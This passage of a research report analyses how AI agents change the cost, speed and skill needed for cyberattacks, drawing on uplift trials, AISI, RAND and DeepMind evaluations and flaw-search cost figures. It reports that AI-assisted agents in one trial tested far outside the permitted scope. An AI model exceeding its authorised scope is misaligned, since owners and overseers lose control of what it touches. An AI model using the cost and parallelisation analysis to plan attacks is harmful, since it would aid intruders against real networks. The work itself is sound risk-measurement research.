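Copies of an agent can shorten an attack by dividing the work or by all attempting the same task until one succeeds. In AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of 12 runs cost about $50. An attacker who started all 12 at once and stopped them when the fastest succeeded would have spent around $600, if the others used tokens at a similar rate. That is about 3.6 times the median cost of a single run, for an attack that finishes in about a third of the median time.

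AISI itself must have run several copies at once, because the 12 runs add up to more than 120 hours and Constantin reports that testing lasted from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours.

Dividing the work among several agents saves time only on steps that don't depend on one another. Agents can examine different programs for flaws at the same time, but an agent can't use a password until another has found it. If four hours of a ten-hour attack must happen in order and 12 agents share the remaining six, the attack takes 4.5 hours. A thousand agents would still need just over four hours. Twelve agents in one network may also set off more alarms than one. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now probably need active defenders because AI has become too capable for simpler settings.

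Parallel agents help most when an attacker has many targets or many flaws to investigate. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 in four. Heelan concluded that a group's main limit may soon be its "token throughput over time" rather than the number of hackers it employs. A group with ten experts can have only ten people working at once, but with enough money it can run hundreds of agents one week and none the next.

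*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make more attacks profitable, including attacks on unusual or custom-built systems that were once too much work. Preparing for each system used to take hours of skilled labour. If agents do that preparation in parallel, an attacker can study a thousand small systems in the time it once took to study a few, though each system must still be worth more than the cost of the tokens used to attack it.

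An attack's clock time matters most relative to how long the defender takes to detect it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the security firm Mandiant's figures on dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a network before detection. The median was 14 days in 2025. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy would fit into that period several times. But dwell times come mostly from human intruders, who may work slowly to avoid notice, and an agent that acts faster could be caught sooner.

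Attacks were already getting faster before agents could run them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites figures from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showing that the average time attackers took to steal data fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024. Many thefts took less than an hour. Unit 42 also simulated a ransomware attack in which agents completed every stage in about 25 minutes. That is how fast the sequence can run without delays, but a real attacker may need days to obtain a login or have to wait for a victim to open a message.

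### From disclosure to exploitation

Once a flaw is disclosed, attackers race to exploit it before defenders install the patch. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examines how long attackers take, using the public Zero Day Clock dataset of 3,549 pairs of a catalogued flaw and an exploit for it, drawn from ten sources. The average time from disclosure to exploit fell from years to hours. Since 2018, the share of exploited flaws that had an exploit within 24 hours of disclosure has roughly tripled, and so has the share that had one on or before the day of disclosure. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) also has a chapter on what the company calls the disappearance of predictive lead time.

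Most of the fall happened between 2018 and 2023, before general-purpose security agents worked, and *Certifying Ghosts* does not attribute it to them. The most striking figure, an average of about three hours for flaws from 2026, is also the least certain. It is the average as of 1 July 2026, excluding extreme values, and is based on only about 73 cases. An earlier draft used the website's own projection for the year, about five days.

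Unfinished years make exploitation look faster than it is. By July, a flaw disclosed in January 2026 could not have a recorded delay of more than six months between disclosure and exploitation. If attackers exploited half of a year's flaws within a day and the other half after exactly a year, an average taken six months into the year would cover only the fast half and be a day or less. An average taken years later would be about six months. The figure for 2026 will probably rise as slower exploits appear.

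The dataset also mixes attacks with the publication of exploit code. Some of its sources list flaws that attackers have used against real victims, while others, such as ExploitDB and Metasploit, collect exploit code that anyone can study or run. Publishing code doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack. When an exploit existed before disclosure, the short delay doesn't measure how fast attackers react to an announcement, because they already knew about the flaw.

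To measure whether agents have shortened the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, researchers could calculate the share of flaws disclosed each month that attackers exploited within a fixed period, such as seven days. Attackers would then have the same time to exploit each month's flaws, and flaws that nobody exploited would remain in the count. Researchers would need to count flaws exploited before disclosure separately. An increase in the share would not prove that agents caused it, since attackers may also have become more numerous or better organised. Investigators would need evidence of how the attackers wrote their exploits, which victims rarely have.

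## Expertise: experiments with people who have or lack AI help

Logs record how many tokens and hours an attack took, but not how much the attacker had to know. Common Criteria evaluators use a table to assign points for expertise. Researchers can also measure its value by experiment, giving some people AI help, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups achieve. The difference AI access makes is called uplift. If AI lets a beginner do what used to require an expert, the attack may have become cheaper even though the attacker spends more on tokens.

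Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, an American research institute, has applied it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI has used it for harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the gain from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. The word also implies that AI helps, although some trials have found that it doesn't.

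### Three measures of uplift

Let p₁ be the share of people who complete an attack with AI and p₀ the share who complete it without. Uplift can be the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. It can also be a ratio of times, t₀/t₁, where t₀ and t₁ are the average times that finishers take without and with AI. In this invented example, the three measures disagree about who benefits more:

| | Novices | Experts |
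|---|---|---|
| Complete the attack without AI | 2% | 60% |
| Complete the attack with AI | 10% | 80% |
| Average time of finishers without AI | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time of finishers with AI | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Difference in completion | 8 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of completion | 5 | 1.3 |
| Ratio of times | 1.2 | 4 |

Experts gain more from AI as measured by the difference in completion rates or the ratio of times, but novices gain more as measured by the ratio of completion rates. If 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices each try once, AI adds 200 successes among the experts and 80 among the novices. The ratio of completion rates shows how AI changes the labour cost of a success. An attacker who pays novices for a day per attempt needs 50 days of work per success without AI and ten with it. The ratio of times matters most when the attacker is racing a defender.

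### Practice, difficulty and random assignment

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of this kind that Meta ran on its own staff. Of the 62 volunteers, half were experts in offensive security and half were novices with other technical jobs. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different one with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With AI, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without AI.

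Everyone used AI second, so the trial could not separate the effect of AI from that of practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have reused methods from the first hour, which would make the AI look more useful. Other problems would make it look less useful. Scheduled meetings may have left some volunteers short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers while observers were watching. Any difference in difficulty between the two challenges would also affect the result.

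Random assignment deals with most of these problems. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each person attempted two challenges in random order, with AI help on one chosen at random. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand the code, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and false information from the AI sometimes harmed their search for flaws. But understanding a program is only part of an attack, so the result doesn't show that the novices could have exploited what they found.

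Competitions have more participants but usually let them choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The gap may partly reflect differences between the teams that chose to use AI and those that didn't. Case studies have few participants. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) compared one of themselves, a beginner who used an AI framework, with 29 people who had attempted a national competition's challenges. They did not run significance tests, because one person's results can show that something is possible but can't give an average effect.

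### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 participants eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each made up of connected hacking tasks. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

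On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

The size of the trial helps to explain this. If half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and roughly half of them completed the chain, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 22 points. An observed uplift of 18 points would then be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a margin of about 31 points. RAND would have needed about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance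 of detecting a true uplift of 18 points.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to continue, but not to help equally at every later step. Such help could increase the number of people who try hacking, but a trial that recruits participants and gives them a task cannot measure this effect.

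The safeguards on the commercial models used in the trial probably reduced the uplift. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up messages. Criminals with an open-weight model might gain more, since AISI ran into few refusals when it tested such models.

### Floors, ceilings and finishers

Almost nobody completed RAND's harder chains, with or without AI. When completion is near zero in both groups, the difference between them is also near zero, however much AI helped with the earlier steps. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and people get stuck on the second without AI and on the ninth with it. The trial would show no uplift in completion, although people with AI completed seven more steps. A slightly better model might then let many people finish, and uplift would seem to appear suddenly.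 Counting completed steps would have shown the earlier progress.

A ceiling effect also hides uplift. If everyone can already complete a task without AI, AI can't raise the completion rate.

The ratio of times has a different problem, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose 20 of 100 novices finish without AI, in an average of three hours. With AI, 20 people of the same ability finish in an hour and a half, and another 18, who would have failed without it, finish in six hours. The average for finishers with AI is

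(20 × 1.5 + 18 × 6)/38 = 3.6 hours.

AI appears to slow people down, even though it halved the time of the ablest novices and let 18 more succeed. The same error can also create an apparent speedup. If the ablest 20 still take three hours with AI and the other 18 finish in one hour, the average falls from three hours to about 2.1. AI then seems to make people about one and a half times faster, although it sped up nobody who could already do the task.

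RAND's figure of 2.2 therefore doesn't mean that a given novice would finish 2.2 times faster with AI. The bias may be larger for novices than for technical participants, because AI seems to have had a greater effect on which novices finished. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because it makes the groups comparable only if everyone assigned to them is included.

Researchers can avoid the bias by comparing the share of each whole group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on. They can also count everyone who fails as having taken the full eight hours. In the first example, the average would then be 7.0 hours without AI and 6.3 with it. Wan and colleagues plotted completion against time, but for each phase they included only people who had started it. Their figures for later phases therefore depended on who had got through the earlier ones.

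### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported a retest of RAND's challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, including the hard ones that had defeated nearly all the participants. Each took under an hour, and model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

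The retest differed from the trial in several ways, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The models were newer, and the agent could run commands and read their results, whereas people with a chatbot had to decide what to ask and apply the answers themselves. RAND's own researchers had also replaced the participants. Putting the 2025 models into an agent, and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the effect of the agent from that of the models.

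A live university competition provides some evidence that both mattered. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 competitors an AI assistant for 24 hours and ran agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and its model use cost $96.32. Competitors often gave their assistant poor instructions or too little information, which the agents avoided by directing themselves. But with weaker models, all four agent designs did similarly badly.

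The competition also suggests that skill with AI can partly replace skill in hacking. Participants who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for security problems scored competitively. Some who knew more about hacking but had little experience with AI solved few challenges. Only 41 people took part, so these groups were small.

RAND's retest can't be used to estimate uplift because it had no novices and no control group. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that people without cyber expertise could now solve the challenges if they could install Claude Code. That is plausible because the prompts required so little knowledge, but some novices would still fail to install Claude Code, give up when a process stopped responding or misunderstand the task. The retest is consistent with 60% of novices succeeding, which would put uplift on the hard chains close to 60 percentage points, or with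 95% succeeding, which would put it close to 95. Low-skilled criminals have used agents in real intrusions, but those cases don't show how many others tried and failed.

The cost of less than $20 could also be too low for a fresh attack. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target before every run. Real attackers may sometimes make the same savings if a company has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier break-in. The figure also excludes the researchers' time.

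### What skill still buys

In a November 2026 trial reported in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. Those with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model. Everyone had eight hours and a copy of the same network.

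The testers began with one network address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. They could reach only the outer part of the network directly, and had to break through it to get to the internal machines. The researchers gave each confirmed finding between one point, for minor information, and eight, for complete control of a machine. They also ran the agent once without a human:

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone, one run |
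|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | |
| Had a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | No |
| Tested something outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. The share of people who reached internal machines was 50 percentage points higher with AI, or 4.3 times the share without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, running from about 24 to 76 points if one ignores the pairing. All 40 people got into the outer part of the network, so a trial that stopped there would have found no uplift in access.

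Each tester received about $150, and model use added about 5%, or $7.50, for each person with AI. Dividing these amounts by the success rates of 15% without AI and 65% with it gives a rough cost of $1,000 and $242, respectively, for each tester who reached an internal machine. The saving depends on the model's low price. The median tester used 469 million tokens, which would have cost about $400 at the average price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. Each success would then have cost about $850, unless the more expensive model used fewer tokens or succeeded more often.

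The agent alone scored more than the average person with AI but never reached an internal machine. It kept examining one web application in the outer network and found many weaknesses there, but none led further. One tester told the agent to leave that application when progress stalled and return to another, which led to the internal network. When another tester's agent reported that it had exhausted its options, the tester asked for a broader search, and the agent then found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

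In these cases, experience helped people decide where to spend the remaining time and when to doubt the agent. One tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent why. The agent found the problem and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. Across the trial, people intervened 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do next.

People who intervened more often tended to score higher, but intervening may not have caused the higher scores, because someone who gets further into a network has more decisions to make. Of two testers who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third intervened only 27 times and scored 126, but used about three times as many tokens. Using more tokens may therefore replace some human direction, although we can't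 tell how much from a few individual results.

Skill also led to different attacks. Twelve of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network entered through the same web application. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that none of the AI-assisted testers could exploit. The human-only group also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. If many attackers use the same model, a defender who fixes one flaw may stop most of them, while a skilled person may still find another route. This is another reason to doubt that attacks by copies of one model can be treated as independent.

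The results also still needed checking. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that AI-assisted testers submitted, compared with about 19% of those from people without AI. They also had more findings to review, because AI-assisted testers submitted about three times as many. Testing outside the permitted area rose even more sharply, from 8 actions to 505. Criminals have no such limits, but needless activity on other machines could raise an alarm. Yu and colleagues did not score detection, so the trial doesn't show whether AI made the attacks easier to detect.

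The evidence that an agent needs a person's help to break into a network is weaker than the evidence that AI helps people. It comes from one failed run, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an agent that succeeds in up to 95% of its runs. The run also tested only one inexpensive model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, though that was a different network and nobody was monitoring it. Stronger models may already make some of the decisions that experienced testers made for DeepSeek's model.

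In the university competition, by contrast, people often held the AI back. The difference may come from the tasks. A CTF challenge has a defined goal and a clear test of success, whereas an agent in an open network has to choose among many possible targets, and a series of real but unimportant findings can look like progress.

### How trials age and what they need

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, nearly nine months after the trial began. Its retest describes what agents could do in April, so the finding that AI users could rarely complete the hard chains was already out of date as a guide to current risk when it was published. If AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months held from the trial's start to its publication, horizons would have grown almost fourfold.

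Repeating a trial is also slow, because researchers have to recruit new people for every new model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people between July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift trials. One said that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". People's ability to use AI can also change. Another interviewee expected a beginner who had never used AI to gain little from it at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

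Models can change during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study found that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the trial no longer measures the effect of a single system. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version, and Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to it until the study ends.

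Control group participants, who are supposed to work without AI, can easily open a chatbot in another window. Suppose 30% of people complete a task with AI and 10% without, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group's rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Researchers can lend participants computers that block AI services, or let them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty and exclude the results of those who do. They also have to decide what the control group may use. Comparing AI users with a group that has ordinary web search estimates the effect of having AI at all, while comparing them with a group that has last year's model estimates what a new release adds.

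Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, who may give up sooner than someone expecting a ransom. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Not telling graders which participants had AI removes only the graders' bias. Researchers can measure skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups, as Yu and colleagues partly did when they formed their pairs.

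Most trials are also too small to detect moderate effects. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. For new causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines* allows a 0.5% chance of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. At that threshold, and under the same assumptions as before, detecting an 18-point uplift would take about 200 novices in each group instead of 120. Publishing a confidence interval would at least let readers tell whether a trial found little effect or was too small to detect a moderate one.

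A trial could stay useful for longer if its tasks ranged from easy to far beyond current ability and the researchers recorded progress at every step. Researchers could also run the agent alone many times on the same tasks and repeat those runs whenever a stronger model appears. If the agent improved sharply, the old human results would need replacing. To connect uplift with cost, researchers would have to record the tokens used, hours worked and time spent checking for every participant, including those who failed.

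## Adding up the stages of an attack

An attacker pays for every stage of an attack, so an agent that makes one stage almost free may leave much of the bill unchanged. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, and an agent makes finding and exploiting a flaw 20 times cheaper:

| Stage | Cost before | Share of total | Cost after | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target | $500 | 5% | $500 | 12% |
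| Find and exploit a flaw | $6,000 | 60% | $300 | 7% |
| Move through the network | $2,500 | 25% | $2,500 | 58% |
| Finish | $1,000 | 10% | $1,000 | 23% |
| Total | $10,000 | | $4,300 | |

The whole attack becomes only 2.3 times cheaper. Even if the flaw cost nothing, the attacker would still pay $4,000 for the rest. In general, if a stage accounts for a share s of the total and becomes k times cheaper, the cost of the attack falls by a factor of

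1/(1 − s + s/k).

This cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2.5 in the example. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole program.

Moving through the network is now the most expensive stage. If defenders double its cost, they add 25% to the cost of the original attack but 58% to the cost of the cheaper one.

The saving also depends on how often the attacker reuses the flaw. Someone who uses it against 20 companies already pays $300 per company for it, and $4,300 per company in all. Making that stage 20 times cheaper cuts its cost to $15 and the total to $4,015, a saving of less than 7%, compared with 57% for an attacker with a single target.

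Failures late in an attack make the early stages more important. Suppose the attacker gets through the network only half the time, and after each failure must start again with a new target and a new flaw. A success then takes an average of two attempts at the first three stages, which costs $19,000 without the agent and $7,600 with it.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a way to find which stages of an attack AI makes cheaper. They compared it to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the prices of a basket of typical goods. Their basket contains typical attacks, and the prices are the costs of each stage.

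To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. People had asked for help with such things as researching known flaws, writing scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. The researchers also used records of major incidents and Mandiant's investigations of real break-ins. They selected types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and ended up with seven:

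- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants harmful code in web pages that other people visit
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

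To find the bottleneck stages, Rodriguez and colleagues next drew a list of candidates from Mandiant's data and checked it by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onward, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage, they gave a range of working days and direct expenses, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. Two experts estimated costs for seven of the attacks, and one expert did so for each of the other six, with feedback from a second. The researchers converted the days to dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

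The table gives their averages, using the stages of the cyber kill chain. The last column applies the formula above to each average share:

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Fall in total cost if the stage were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 | 1.24-fold |
| Weaponization (preparing the attack tools) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 | 1.56-fold |
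| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 | 1.09-fold |
| Exploitation (using the flaw) | 4 | 10% | $19,300 | 1.11-fold |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 | 1.03-fold |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 | 1.07-fold |
| Actions on objectives (reaching the goal) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 | 1.21-fold |

Weaponization and exploitation roughly correspond to the $6,000 stage in the example. Together they account for about 46% of the average attack's cost, so making both free would cut that cost by less than half. But costs vary widely between attacks. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts also found that costs were spread more evenly across the stages in major data breaches than in other attacks.

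Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private collection of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In some, the agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it had to avoid detection or move through a simulated network.

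The framework's last step is to run the challenges and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which should show how much cheaper a model makes an attack. The score could include how long the model takes compared with a person, its success rate, the skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and a chart of potential savings by stage for the first model they tested, but no dollar amounts.

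That model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of the same generic approach. The researchers concluded that it could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but would not give them breakthrough abilities. It could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and later tests that allowed hundreds of actions suggest this limit may have held it back.

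The model did best where the experts had estimated the lowest costs. It succeeded in 40% of the tests on staying hidden, 30% on malware development, 11% on information gathering and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers linked its skill at staying hidden mainly to installation and to command and control. These two stages together account for less than 10% of the average attack's cost, so even an agent that did all their work for free would directly save an attacker less than that. But an attacker caught at either stage can lose everything spent on the earlier ones, so staying hidden is probably worth more than the direct cost of the work. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, argued that other evaluations often neglect hiding and keeping long-term access, even though AI could be particularly effective at both.

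### From single stages to whole attacks

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved both as intended.

These scores aren't directly comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's single success, because Google gave the agents different tools and made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the scores, like OpenAI's results on its own ranges, don't show how many attempts a solution takes.

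Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy for models and commissioned 13 harder ones that require the agent to carry out a complete, multi-stage attack. They cover all seven types of attack in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below its "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, the level at which a model without safeguards might create a heightened risk of severe harm. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive entry on Google's document for the next version, records the same conclusion.

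An agent can do well on individual stages and still fail at whole attacks because the chance of failure grows with each added stage. Suppose it has a 10% chance of completing each of four stages. Given 50 attempts at any one stage, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. But it would complete all four in a row only once in 10,000 runs on average, so 200 runs would give it just a 2% chance of completing the attack.

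The cost then depends on whether the attacker can save the agent's progress. If each attempt at a stage costs $1 and the agent can resume where it failed, it needs an average of ten attempts per stage, or $40 for all four stages. If it has to start from the beginning after each failure, the expected cost is about $11,100. Real attackers can often resume, because a stolen password keeps working until somebody changes it. But defenders who notice a failure may cut off all the access the attacker has gained, so the $11,100 figure is more realistic for a well-guarded network.

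By late 2026, the best models could reliably complete multi-stage attacks, at least against an unmonitored network such as AISI's Zero Energy range. This shows that the gap between solving stages and completing attacks can close within about a year. The result comes from different models on a different test, so it doesn't show how well these models would do on Google's 13 challenges.

### The successful run and the whole search

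Researchers have published more cost figures for finding and exploiting software flaws than for any other stage. These figures can differ several hundredfold depending on whether they cover only the run that succeeded or the whole search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

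The total in the $10,000 example depends heavily on which figure we use. If finding and exploiting the flaw costs $50, the whole attack costs $4,050. If the attacker has to pay for a $20,000 search, the attack costs $24,000, more than twice as much as without AI.

The larger figure may be too high for an attacker with several uses for the results, because the OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, each would have cost about $500. But many findings would be useless for a break-in. Even the most serious one let an attacker crash a computer remotely but not get into it. If one finding in ten offered a way in, each usable flaw would cost about $5,000, not much less than the $6,000 in the example. The attacker would also have to pay for writing the exploit.

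A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several important flaws, although Carlini and colleagues thought the one they described in detail would be hard to exploit.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) tested an earlier web-testing agent, MAPTA, on much easier targets. Using OpenAI's GPT-5, MAPTA attempted 104 challenges, each a small web application with a planted flaw. It solved 80, and the full set of attempts cost $21.38. The median cost was 7.3 cents for a solved challenge and 35.7 cents for a failed one. With the failed attempts included, the total comes to 26.7 cents per solved challenge, nearly four times the median for a solved challenge.

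David and Gervais suggested stopping an attempt after about 40 actions, five minutes or 30 cents, since most successful attempts had finished by then. The median failure cost only about six cents more than the 30-cent limit, so stopping early would save money mainly on the longest failures.

The researchers also tested MAPTA on private copies of ten popular open-source web applications, with access to the source code. It found 19 flaws in six of the applications and none in the other four. The ten tests cost $36.75 in total, or about $1.90 per flaw. The four tests that found nothing cost about $2 each, while the other six averaged nearly $5. In the challenges, by contrast, failed attempts cost more than successful ones. A possible reason is that each challenge contains a planted flaw, so the agent has reason to keep searching until it finds it, whereas in a real application it can stop without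 finding one.

| Search | Cost of one run | Cost of the whole search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Under $50 for the run that found the most serious flaw | Under $20,000 | That flaw and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| Ten web applications, MAPTA | $3.67 on average | $36.75 | 19 flaws in six applications |
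| 104 web challenges, MAPTA | $0.07 for the median success | $21.38 | 80 challenges solved |

The table doesn't show that finding flaws became more expensive between 2025 and 2026. Experts had examined OpenBSD and FFmpeg for decades, and automated tools had tested FFmpeg especially heavily, so the easy flaws were gone. The cost of a search depends at least as much on the target as on the model. Searching a company's little-tested software could cost less than the $20,000 it took to search OpenBSD.

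### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and a new model may improve one skill more than the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index, and most of them measure exploit writing. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

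Anthropic tested whether its models could write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already repaired in one component of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same price per attempt, an exploit became about 90 times cheaper. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much per attempt, an exploit still became 18 times cheaper, which is close to the factor of 20 in the example. But these savings apply only to writing the exploit. If an attacker spends $3,000 of the $6,000 on finding the flaw and that cost stays the same, an 18-fold fall in the cost of writing the exploit reduces the $10,000 total to about $7,200.

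Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview had made flaws cheaper to find. In May 2026, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the new model. If spending on searches also rose about 3.6-fold, each flaw cost as much to find as before. Earlier models may also have been able to find many of the same flaws. A security start-up reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for it.

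To settle the question, researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget to search the same software. An Anthropic test comes close. It gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview's cost per crash would therefore be lower only if each of its runs cost less than about 2.3 times as much as a run with the older models.

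The difference was greater for serious results. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, or one for every 700 runs. Neither older model gained full control of any, so at 95% confidence each would need more than 2,300 runs on average for each success. The test combines finding a flaw with exploiting it, so it can't show how much less effort finding one alone now takes.

### Checking what the agent found

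The cost of finding a real flaw also depends on how many of the agent's reports are wrong. Suppose a search uses $10,000 worth of tokens and produces 100 reports, and an expert paid $100 an hour needs three hours to check each one. Checking them all costs $30,000, which brings the total to $40,000. If 80 of the reports describe real flaws, each real flaw costs $500. If only 20 do, each costs $2,000.

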